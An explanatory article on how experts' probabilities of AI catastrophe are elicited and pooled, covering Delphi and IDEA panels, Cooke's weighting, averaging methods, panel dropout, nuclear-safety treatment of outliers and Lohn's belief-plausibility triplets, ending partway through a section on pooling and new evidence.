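# Expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk, and what happens when high estimates are rejected

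## What a catastrophe probability is and how experts are asked for one

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often express them as the probability that AI will kill some stated share of humanity, or all of it, by some date. The figures come from surveys, panels of forecasters and individuals speaking for themselves. Nobody can calculate them from records, because no such catastrophe has happened. Researchers instead use expert elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining probabilities from knowledgeable people when data are too scarce to calculate them. Nuclear engineers used it decades before anyone applied it to AI.

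Expert estimates for AI differ widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems act on human goals and values) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". His post, quoted in Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, set off a public dispute. A few months earlier, an expert panel had given much lower figures, even for a less severe catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5% if AI progresses rapidly and 1% if it progresses slowly.

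The gap is wider than it looks because human extinction would also count as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate must therefore also put the probability of that smaller harm above 10%, and by 2036 instead of 2050.

Outside the panels, people informally call such a number their p(doom), meaning their probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Scribner (2026) collected some in *Here's how AI could kill us all*: 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who founded AMI Labs, said only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Scribner points out that these people are not all estimating the same event. Some mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse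 of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The more formal term, existential catastrophe, covers extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but the exact wording of its definition also varies between studies.

### Degrees of belief

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* distinguishes probabilities that describe frequencies from those that describe beliefs. The chance of rolling a six is a frequency, since about a sixth of the rolls come up six if you roll the die often enough. We can't count AI catastrophes across many human histories in the same way, so Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, or degree of belief. Someone who holds it thinks the event is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten balls.

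Two people can hold different degrees of belief without either having made a mistake in arithmetic. Some combinations are still mistakes. Nobody can coherently give extinction 5% and the death of a tenth of humanity 3% over the same period. Estimates that depend on an assumption, known as conditional forecasts, also have to fit together with unconditional ones. Take a person who accepts the panel's 1% for slow progress and 5% for rapid progress, thinks the two equally likely and rules out anything in between. That person must give an overall figure of 3%:

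0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%

Elicitation can expose incoherence of this kind. It cannot show that a coherent set of beliefs fits the world.

### Fixing the question first

Safety engineers usually describe a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this scheme to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. A likelihood has no definite meaning if the scenario and consequences are left vague.

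Expert estimates depend heavily on how much harm the event must cause. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For an event that kills a tenth of humanity by the same deadline, the median was 5% or 1%. A journalist could therefore truthfully report either that experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not or that they think one is very unlikely. The deadline also matters. The 1% figure assumes slow progress, and on the same assumption the median is 0.08% by 2030.

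Experts can also disagree about whether AI caused a catastrophe, such as when terrorists use a chatbot to help them make a pathogen or an automated warning system starts a nuclear war. Some of the panel's members thought AI was so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated pandemics and wars as mostly separate dangers. Unless the question specifies what counts as caused by AI, a disagreement about causation can look like a disagreement about danger.

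Small words also go missing after the fact. Hubinger wrote "more than 10%", which is a floor, and Maxwell's headline turned it into "10%".

### Why nobody can mark the answers

The usual way to judge forecasters is to compare their probabilities with what happened. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Over hundreds of questions, the scores separate good forecasters from bad ones, and researchers use such records to identify superforecasters, generalists with a history of accurate short-range forecasts. A long record also shows calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events that a calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely will happen.

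None of this helps much with a single improbable event. Suppose one person gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and the ten years pass safely. The first person thought that outcome 90% likely and the second thought it 99% likely, so the evidence favours the second by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. An observer would need about 32 safe decades to reach odds of 20 to 1, assuming the decades were independent and the underlying risk stayed constant. If extinction does occur, the evidence favours the first person by 10 to 1, but no one is left to record it.

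*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) contrasts ordinary forecasts, where the outcome eventually becomes known, with conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under specified assumptions. A forecast that assumes slow AI progress can't be checked against an outcome if progress turns out to be fast.

### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Because nobody can check the experts' answers, researchers focus on how they ask. One way is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s. As Lorenz and Fritz describe it, each expert receives the same briefing material and, working alone, returns a probability with written reasons. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of where the estimates agree and differ, including the outliers' reasons. The experts then revise or keep their numbers, and the cycle repeats until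 the estimates settle. Three rounds typically take three to four months. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study with 272 AI experts.

Anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous one without repercussions. It does not remove the pressure to conform, because everyone can still see the middle of the group's estimates. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe Delphi as "hopefully moving towards consensus" and warn that methods relying on interaction can fail to overcome bad group dynamics. When a Delphi panel converges, the written reasons are the only clue to whether its members persuaded each other or just moved towards the middle.

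The IDEA protocol, a later variant, drops the aim of consensus. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, set out the sequence:

1. The organisers recruit a deliberately mixed group.
2. Each member investigates the questions, clears up what they mean and privately gives a first set of estimates.
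3. The organisers show members how their estimates compare with everyone else's.
4. The group discusses the differences, looking above all for places where people have read the question differently, and each member privately gives a second and final estimate.
5. The organisers combine the final estimates by calculation, with no negotiation over the result.

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues in biotechnology, explains that keeping scores anonymous and not seeking agreement is meant to stop peer pressure from distorting individual judgements.

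In the four-step format that Hemming and colleagues used, a member states the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and then how confident they are that the truth lies inside the range. Starting with the extremes makes people think about how they might be wrong before they settle on a number. The confidence figure lets analysts convert everyone's range to the same confidence level. If a member gives a range of 40 to 100 around a best guess of 60 and is 60% sure of it, linear stretching turns that into a range of about 33 to 113 at 80% confidence. This method works badly for very small probabilities. Stretching a range of 0.1% to 5% around a best guess of 1% in the same way puts the lower end below zero. Some studies that ask for probabilities, such as *Assessment of the Current Surveillance System for Human Leptospirosis in Ecuador*, leave out the confidence step.

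There is decent evidence that the IDEA procedure helps, at least on questions whose answers can be checked. Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people in eight randomly assigned groups 14 questions about the future state of the Great Barrier Reef, then compared their answers with monitoring data. The pooled group judgements were almost always more accurate than the individual ones, and discussion followed by revision improved the answers further. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) have since adapted IDEA to AI-assisted cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, arguing that historical data are too scarce. The reef results are a reason to prefer IDEA to an informal poll, but they provide little evidence about how accurate its answers are on human extinction.

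### Cooke's test questions

A panel still has to decide how much each member's opinion should count. In 1988, the risk analyst Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed that analysts test the experts and weight their opinions by the results. Colson and Cooke describe this method, which its users call the classical model.

Each expert answers every question with three values: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one with even odds on either side, and a high one that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. Mixed in with the questions of real interest are test questions from the same field. The experts do not know the answers to these, but the analysts do or soon will. If an expert's ranges deserve the 90% confidence she attaches to them, about one true value in ten should fall outside. Three misses in ten could still be bad luck, since a well-calibrated expert would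 do that badly about 7% of the time. For four misses the figure is 1%, and for five it is 0.2%. A probability of this kind becomes the expert's accuracy score. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, and the weight follows from the two:

weight ∝ accuracy × information, or zero if accuracy falls below a cutoff

Within a panel, experts' information scores typically differ by a factor of about three, while their accuracy scores differ by factors of thousands or more, so an expert can't make up for inaccurate estimates by making them more precise.

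Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 in which about 320 established specialists took such tests. Only 87 scored above 0.05, the conventional level below which statisticians reject the hypothesis that an expert's stated ranges are accurate. In one study, on invasive species in the Great Lakes, seven of nine experts received a weight of zero. Combining the other two experts' estimates was far more accurate than weighting all nine equally, but the analysts measured this on the same thirteen questions they had used to set the weights, which makes the method look better than it is. Reputation is a poor substitute for testing, because in the studies that Colson and Cooke review, experts' rankings of one another tracked seniority and publications but not performance.

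Cooke's method is hard to apply to AI catastrophe because the test questions have to be close to the target, and it is unclear what they would be. General-knowledge questions are useless because experts do no better on them than other people and the scores do not predict performance in the field. Analysts can ask about next year's AI benchmark results, and those forecasts do get scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both domain experts (panel members chosen for knowledge of the subject) and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three such benchmarks. But skill at forecasting how fast AI will advance may not carry over to forecasting whether a fast-advancing AI would kill people. The Institute plans to identify its most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics, which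 is probably as close to Cooke's method as anyone can get for now.

Cooke and Louis Goossens have also described the limits of expert judgement. Their example of an ideal target is the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which scientists could measure in theory but not in practice. Their example of an unsuitable one is the behaviour of a god, for which there are no relevant measurements and no relevant science. AI catastrophe falls somewhere between the two. Researchers can and do test AI systems, but the outcome also depends on what companies, governments and attackers choose to do. Colson and Cooke note that "predictive expertise may not exist" for outcomes highly dependent on behaviour, so a sceptic could reasonably doubt that expert judgement is useful here.

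### Two precedents

Governments and scientists have asked experts about rare disasters before. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise the practice in 1975 and found large differences between its experts. Its later study of five American nuclear plants, NUREG-1150, was published in 1990 and took several years. By Lorenz and Fritz's account, it used several hundred experts, who estimated hundreds of quantities. Breaking an accident into small steps made the job manageable, because an engineer who cannot sensibly guess the chance of a meltdown may know a lot about how a particular pump fails. Experts have no agreed list of such steps for an AI catastrophe.

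The other precedent is a study of ice sheets by Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. They turned to experts because computer models of ice sheets, despite years of progress, had severe limitations as predictors. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reproduces one of the questions, which asked how many millimetres each of three processes in Greenland would add to sea level, relative to 2000–2010, given a global temperature rise of 5 °C by 2100. The question specifies the unit, the deadline and the assumed warming. Following Cooke's method, the experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% values and were weighted by their answers to test questions.

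For the same warming, the 95% value for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2200 was 7.5 metres, and Bamber and colleagues advised planners to use scenarios of more than 2 metres of total rise this century. In a University of Bristol news release, the co-author Willy Aspinall said that attending only to the "likely" range could mislead decision-makers about the true risks. The team could recommend planning for the extreme outcome without thinking it probable. But they had physical measurements and test questions to support their estimates, which panels on AI extinction do not have.

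### What bends the numbers

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen, whether or not it is relevant. To avoid this, Hemming and colleagues left past data and trends out of their questionnaire unless a question was unclear without them. A panel member who has just read about Hubinger's 10% may well start from that figure. Delphi and IDEA both deliberately show members the group's figures, so the private first round is worth keeping as a record of what members thought beforehand.

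Experts in Cooke's tests are repeatedly overconfident, giving ranges too narrow to contain the true value. The four-step format reduces this overconfidence. An estimate for a single yes-or-no event has no range to check, and an overconfident person instead gives a probability too close to 0% or 100%.

Rounding can badly distort small probabilities. A respondent who thinks in whole percentages has to round the panel's 0.08%, or one chance in 1,250, either to 0%, which treats the catastrophe as impossible, or to 1%, which is more than twelve times larger. People seldom have much feeling for the difference between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand, but for a catastrophe that difference may determine whether anyone should act.

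Finally, people choose whether to take part, which can bias a panel in ways that making it larger does not correct. Hemming and colleagues emailed 305 potential participants to get their 76, and nobody had much reason to find questions about coral and water temperature absurd. If the questions are about AI extinction, people who find the idea absurd may ignore the invitation and people who have built careers on preventing it will probably answer, so the panel would lean high. A panel of people who build AI for a living could lean low if those who fear it most have already left.

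### Four ways to dismiss a high estimate

Many people, both on and off the panels, reject the high estimates. They do so in different ways, and researchers who treat these all alike will misinterpret their data.

The simplest way to reject a high estimate is to give one near zero. For example, a panel member might enter 0.001% for extinction by 2100 because they think AI still needs people to run the power stations. This is an estimate like any other, and it may be correct.

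Experts can also decline to answer. A machine-learning researcher might answer every question about when AI will reach various abilities but leave the one on extinction blank. If no relevant expertise exists, leaving the question blank is more honest than guessing, but it also excludes the researcher's view from the average.

Some people reject the question itself. An economist might reply that "AI causes a catastrophe" does not describe a definite event, so it cannot be given a probability. That is a fair objection when the question is badly worded. Rejecting the question is easy to confuse with doubting one's own estimate. Scribner quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", but Hinton still gives an estimate of 10% to 20%, so he has not rejected the question.

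The last way is to give other people's numbers no weight. For example, an official reads that a panel's median is 5%, decides that its members have no track record on such questions, and plans as before. None of the four ways is an error by definition, and this one has a respectable precedent in Cooke's method, which gave no weight to seven of the nine Great Lakes experts. The analysts there could justify this with thirteen test questions, but the official has no such test to justify either ignoring the panel or trusting it.

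## Combining a panel's estimates when some members answer close to zero

Panel organisers usually want to combine the members' probabilities into a single published figure. Statisticians call this pooling. The choice of pooling method matters little when the members roughly agree, but it can change the published figure more than tenfold when some answer near zero and others in the tens of percent.

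Ten people on a hypothetical panel estimate the chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their answers, from lowest to highest, are 0%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

### Three kinds of average

The ten answers add up to 88.61%, so their arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 8.9%. Seven of the ten members gave a lower figure, and the 50% answer makes up more than half of the total. The mean makes sense for someone who thinks one of the ten has the right probability but has no idea which. It also suits an official who multiplies probabilities by deaths, because averaging the members' expected death tolls gives the same answer as using their average probability. Members who give low estimates have almost no influence on the mean, which would fall only to 8.7% if the lowest five all changed their answers to 0%.

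The median is the middle value, or with an even number of members, the point halfway between the middle two. Here those are 1% and 2%, so the median is 1.5%. The top member could go from 50% to 99% without changing the median, and so could the members at 10% and 20%, because only the order of the answers counts. This protects the result from one eccentric member, but it also discards the views of a large minority that has good reason to be alarmed, since whichever side has the majority effectively decides the figure.

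The third average works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or odds of 0.25. To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × odds₁₀)^(1/10)

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to averaging their logarithms and converting back. On a logarithmic scale, moving from 1% down to 0.1% is about as big a step as moving from 1% up to 10%. The method therefore suits someone who thinks experts are wrong by a factor, such as ten times too high or too low. It gives members who answer near zero far more influence than the arithmetic mean does.

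The geometric mean of odds multiplies the members' odds together, so one answer of exactly 0% makes the pooled estimate zero, whatever the other nine members think. Analysts avoid this by replacing the 0% with a small value. Replacing it with 0.001% gives a pooled estimate of about 0.8%, and replacing it with 0.00001% gives 0.5%. The analyst's choice between these two values therefore changes the result by more than a third, though nobody on the panel gave either one.

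The answer form can distort the pooled figure similarly. If it only accepts steps of half a percent, the members at 0.01% and 0.1% also have to enter 0%. Replacing all three zeros with 0.001% then lowers the pooled figure from 0.8% to 0.4%.

It would be better to ask the member what they mean by zero. A literal 0% implies that no evidence could change that person's mind, since updating on evidence multiplies the old odds by some factor and zero times anything is zero. Few people who write 0% believe that. Nuclear engineers have had the same difficulty with very rare accidents. One team studying the loss of cooling water in reactors asked its experts how many times more or less likely each event was than a reference case, instead of asking for tiny probabilities directly. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, thought this overcame the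 problems people have with small numbers. An AI panel could ask the member with the lowest estimate to compare the risk with that of a large asteroid impact.

Brothers also had to judge which average the engineers should use. Their experts' estimates were tiny, and some differed from the rest by factors of hundreds or more. In his example, five estimates are close to one in a million and a sixth is a hundred times higher. The arithmetic mean of the six is 17.5 in a million, well above the other five estimates, while the geometric mean is 2.25 in a million. If the sixth estimate is instead a hundred times lower, the arithmetic mean stays closer to the group, at 0.88 in a million, while the geometric mean falls to 0.48 in a million. Brothers favored the geometric mean because most of the real outliers were high, and he argued that one person should not determine the result.

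That is a good argument if the outlier is wrong. Brothers included this condition, saying the lower figure would save needless costs if the outlier was an anomaly. For a reactor part, the harm at stake in wrongly ignoring the outlier is an accident at a plant. For the invented AI panel it is at least 800 million deaths, so an official might reasonably want the high estimates to count for more.

### Removing, weighting and separating members

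Some analysts discard the highest and lowest estimates before averaging. The table shows how this changes the results for the invented panel. The last column uses 0.001% in place of the 0% estimate wherever that estimate is kept.

| Members included | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 8.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Without the 0% member | 9.8% | 2% | 1.7% |
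| Without the 50% member | 4.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Without both | 4.8% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Dropping the highest estimate halves the arithmetic mean, while dropping the lowest hardly changes it. With the geometric mean of odds, dropping the lowest has the larger effect. Even removing one estimate from each end, which looks fair, nearly halves the arithmetic mean and slightly raises the geometric mean. An organiser who chooses a trimming rule after seeing the answers can therefore choose the headline figure. Announcing the rule beforehand prevents this.

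Weighting members by their track record, as Cooke's method does, is easier to defend, but the result can then depend on very few people's estimates, as happened in the Great Lakes study. If two of the ten AI panellists passed a similar test and were weighted equally, their mean could be as low as 0.005% or as high as 35%, depending on which two passed.

An organiser can also publish separate medians for the lower five members of the panel (0.1%) and the upper five (10%). Reporting this hundredfold gap is more informative than reporting 1.5%, an estimate that none of the ten members holds. But there is no natural break between the members at 1% and 2%, so splitting the panel there may divide a continuous range of views into two camps. Grouping members by their reasons would be better. A member at 5% who expects AI companies to lose control of their systems may have more in common with the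 member at 50% than with someone at 2% who is mainly worried about terrorists.

Even if only one panel member disagrees with the rest, the organiser can print that person's estimate and argument next to the pooled figure, as courts print dissenting opinions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks for something close to this in its general manual on expert elicitation. If judgements differ so widely that a single figure is hard to justify, the project team should report each of them so that users can try them in their own calculations. The team must also keep every individual answer and explain how it treated outliers and how much difference that made.

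A more basic doubt about pooling is whether a group can have a probability at all, an old dispute that Brothers mentions. The decision analyst Peter Morris held that only individuals have beliefs, so there is nothing for a group probability to describe. The statistician Glenn Shafer answered that one person can be as divided as a group. The 8.9% figure comes from applying one formula to ten people's conflicting estimates, and Morris's point is still a useful warning against reading it as what "the experts" think.

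### Members who leave and members who give way

All of this assumes that the ten answers reflect what the members believe and that all ten remain at the end. Neither is certain in a Delphi panel, which has repeated rounds.

Suppose the three members of the invented panel with the lowest estimates drop out after the first round because they are bored or annoyed. The median of the remaining seven estimates is 5%, up from 1.5%, and the mean is 12.6%. If the three members with the highest estimates leave instead, the median falls to 0.5% and the mean to 1.2%. Either way, the final report would show a narrower range of opinion even though nobody had changed their mind.

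*Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, a review of Delphi studies used to plan clinical trials, warns that people with minority opinions may be more likely to drop out, which makes the final agreement look stronger than it was. Dropout rates vary a lot. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide for researchers who run such studies, cites one panel of fewer than ten hand-picked experts that lost nobody. A much larger study of surgery for cancer of the oesophagus lost 15% of its professionals and 17% of its patients between the first two rounds.

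There is little direct evidence that the people who leave a panel are dissenters. *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth* describes a Delphi study in which 74 people answered the first round and only 38 completed the second. The researchers found no significant difference between the first-round ratings of those who stayed and those who left, which is mildly reassuring. But they counted a difference as significant only if chance would produce it less than one time in a thousand, and with groups of 38 and 36, such a strict test could easily miss a moderate difference. The subject was also quite different from AI risk. Someone who finds AI extinction absurd may see little point in three more months of questionnaires, whereas people who disagree about the standards for a mental-health programme still think it is worth discussing.

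Organisers can at least check whether members who drop out affect the result. *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* describes a plan for a Delphi study on medical data that would invite everyone to the second round, including people who had skipped the first. The team would then compare the answers of people who left with those of people who stayed, and repeat the analysis using only people who had answered both rounds. An AI panel could do the same with very little extra work, and it should publish the first-round answers of everyone who left.

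Conformity is harder to detect because the members stay on the panel. If each member of the invented panel moved halfway towards the median after seeing it, the range would shrink from 0%–50% to 0.75%–25.75%. The mean would fall from 8.9% to 5.2%, while the median would stay at 1.5%. The organiser could announce that the panel was converging, even though the members had moved only in response to the median and not to any new fact or argument.

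Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated panels of 6 to 50 people and measured their agreement in nine ways, most of which depended heavily on how flexible or stubborn the simulated experts were. A high agreement score may therefore reflect the members' temperament more than the strength of the case. The simulation didn't measure how stubborn real AI researchers are.

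Asking panel members to write down their reasons helps show whether they were persuaded or just gave way to the group. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change* reports on three Delphi surveys on cancer that asked doctors and patients to explain every change that moved an item into a different band of importance. As the title indicates, many changes came from people considering the question from someone else's position. That is a good reason to change an answer about which results matter to patients, but a much weaker reason to change a probability. A member who goes from 0.1% to 2% because other people seem worried has not necessarily learned anything about AI.

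Asking for reasons also helps the organiser tell a considered estimate from a protest. One person may enter 0.01% after working through the routes to catastrophe and finding each one very unlikely, and that estimate belongs in the average. Another may enter the same number because they object to the question. That is closer to a refusal, and the organiser should ask them whether to record it as one. Letting people skip questions does not solve the problem by itself. In one of the nuclear projects that the NRC describes, experts could decline any question they felt unqualified to answer, but they answered nearly all of them, including those outside their own fields. The project team had them rate their own expertise afterwards, but neither the team nor its reviewers thought this worked very well.

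It is hard to decide whether to attach names to the answers. Delphi organisers remove them, but the NRC wants experts who are willing to publish their judgements under their own names, and it tells them to speak for themselves and not for their employers. Someone at an AI company might find it awkward to sign an estimate of 50%, and someone at a safety charity might feel the same about 0%. An organiser could publish the members' names and all their reasons without saying who wrote what, although in a small field readers would probably guess.

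### How nuclear-safety guidance treats an outlier

Earthquake specialists have argued about outliers for longer than AI researchers have, including when assessing risks to nuclear reactors. In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake risk in the United States reached conflicting results. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) then reviewed how such studies used experts. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) summarise its advice in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, and conclude that differences between studies commonly came from how the organisers had run them, not from the geology.

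The committee considers an expert an outlier only if their interpretation is far from everyone else's and they cannot support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid. In one past study, an expert said it was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale would strike throughout a region of the United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give that opinion a fifth of the total weight.

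Budnitz and colleagues avoid this problem by having the panel represent the whole informed scientific community, of which its five members are only a sample. The organiser asks every member, including the outlier, how many other specialists would agree with them. If the outlier admits to being perhaps the only one in a hundred who holds that opinion, the organiser gives it a weight of one in a hundred without having to rule that it is wrong.

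In the invented AI panel, the same procedure would lower the mean from 8.9% to 4.7% if the member at 50% spoke for only one specialist in a hundred. It would raise the mean only to 9.7% if the member at 0% did. People who want to discount the high estimate therefore have much more to gain from the procedure than people who want to discount the low one, at least when the organiser uses the arithmetic mean.

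It also requires the panel to know what the wider community thinks. A National Academies panel that reviewed the committee's advice was not sure experts can judge that. Judging it is even harder for AI, because people disagree about who belongs to the community. Machine-learning researchers, safety researchers, economists and generalist forecasters would all give different answers when asked how many of their colleagues agree, and someone has to decide how many of each to count. The reviewers also suggested that, because the available formulas were so crude, combining opinions by judgement might be at least as valid as combining them mathematically.

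Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four things that experts might agree on: a single value, a probability distribution for that value, a distribution that represents the panel, and a distribution that represents the wider community. Their committee aimed for the last, rather than agreement on the science, because it was the easiest to get. Two AI panellists who put the risk at 0% and 50% will probably never agree on it, but they might both accept that specialists' estimates range from near zero to about one half, with most below 10%. The panellist at 0% can accept that statement without changing their own estimate.

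The committee held that an organiser should weight experts equally only if they are equally credible and equally well informed, and either fully independent or dependent on one another to about the same degree. Full independence is unrealistic for people who read the same papers. The committee therefore recommended long, structured meetings in which each expert evaluates every proposed model instead of defending a favourite. Experts show that they understand an argument by explaining it back to the person who made it. To pass this test, a panellist who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 0% must be able to state the case for 20%, and one who puts it at 50% must be able to state the case for 0.1%.

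In 2018 the NRC issued updated guidelines that are stricter about weak arguments. The evaluators must now cover the range of "technically defensible interpretations". If they judge an interpretation not credible, they must remove it rather than keep it at a token weight just to include everyone, because tiny weights can have unforeseen effects on the results. Independent reviewers follow the whole process and check that the evaluators considered every relevant view and justified what they left out. According to the guidelines, no quantitative test can prove that the evaluators have captured the right range.

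An AI panel would probably struggle to apply the rule about removal fairly. Geologists broadly agree on what counts as a defensible argument about faults and ground motion, but AI experts disagree about which arguments are defensible as well as about the risk itself. Many of those who fear catastrophe rely on long theoretical arguments that sceptics think are worth very little. The guidelines would allow an evaluator to remove the highest estimates because they find such arguments indefensible, or the lowest because they think nobody can defend near-certainty about a new technology.

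### Separating evidence from ignorance

Everything so far takes the members' probabilities as given. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the problem begins with asking for a single probability (*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, 2026). He uses a theory of evidence that Shafer set out in a 1976 book.

Lohn begins with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the probability could be as high as 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the unseen sides. If you go only by the sides you have seen, you might estimate the probability at 1/3.

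For AI, he would have each expert divide 100% into three parts: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). He writes them as a triplet, [C, N, I]. Then:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

The triplet distinguishes two things an expert might mean by answering 0%. [0, 1, 0] means complete certainty that nothing will happen, and [0, 0, 1] means the expert has seen no evidence either way. An ordinary questionnaire records both as zero. In Lohn's system, the first can override everyone else's answers, while the second changes nothing when the analyst combines it with another expert's triplet.

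To show how combining works, Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% sure of catastrophe. Suppose first that neither admits to any ignorance, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. The analyst multiplies the parts on which they agree and the parts on which they conflict:

agreement that it will happen: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03

agreement that it won't: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

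conflict: (0.15 × 0.80) + (0.85 × 0.20) = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what remains, which gives 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%, for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%.

A combined figure of 4.2% looks odd when neither expert went below 15%. The method treats the two estimates as separate sources of evidence and starts from even odds, so any estimate below 50% counts as evidence against catastrophe, and two count for more than one. Brothers gives an example in the opposite direction. If the starting point is 50% and ten independent weather forecasters each say there is a 55% chance of rain, the combined chance is about 90%. That may be right if each has looked at different data, but it is nonsense if they all read the same chart. Dempster's rule with no allowance for ignorance gives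 a probability below one in a thousand trillion when applied to the nine members of the invented panel who gave non-zero answers. Nobody should believe that, because AI experts are nowhere near independent.

The result also depends on what the analyst assumes the experts meant. Lohn interprets the same two experts' estimates in three ways. In the first, any probability an expert doesn't assign to catastrophe counts as belief that it won't happen. In the second, that remainder counts as ignorance. In the third, the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as ignorance. Lohn also tries logarithmic pooling, a relative of the geometric mean, for experts who have read the same evidence but disagree about what it means.

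| Reading of the two experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ignorance | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| No ignorance | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| 30% reliable, shared evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

An analyst who has only the numbers 15% and 20% could use any of these rows. The system is informative only if someone asks the experts for their triplets.

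The choice of rule also matters when one member is certain there will be no catastrophe. If that person is paired with the 20% expert, again assumed to have no ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 0%, so the 20% estimate has no effect on the result. Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0% and a Plausibility of 20%, which preserves some of the disagreement.

One of Lohn's examples uses a real disagreement between two groups of forecasters. The sceptical group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%. The sceptics' triplet could have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Dividing C by C + N gives those same estimates, but Belief is 0.05% for both groups. They would then agree completely on the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about how much evidence there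 is against it.

Nobody asked the groups for triplets, so the example shows only that the gap could arise without a real difference in Belief. Lohn thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest that there is a real difference. The example also depends on his formula for turning triplets into probabilities, which leaves out ignorance. An analyst who instead split each group's ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would get about 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned group, so the same triplets would give a twofold gap instead of a 250-fold one.

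### Pooling before or after new evidence

Lohn prefers logarithmic pooling to simple averaging partly because it has a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. This means that a panel gets the same answer whether it pools its members' probabilities and then updates on shared evidence, or the members each update first and then pool. For a yes-or-no event with equal weights and no ignorance, the property is easy to check because logarithmic pooling is just the geometric mean of odds.

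Suppose two panel members put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and 50%. Both then see evidence they agree is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their odds triple, which raises their estimates to 25% and 75%. The geometric mean of their odds now corresponds to a probability of 50%. Pooling the original estimates the same way gives 25%, and tripling those odds also gives 50%.

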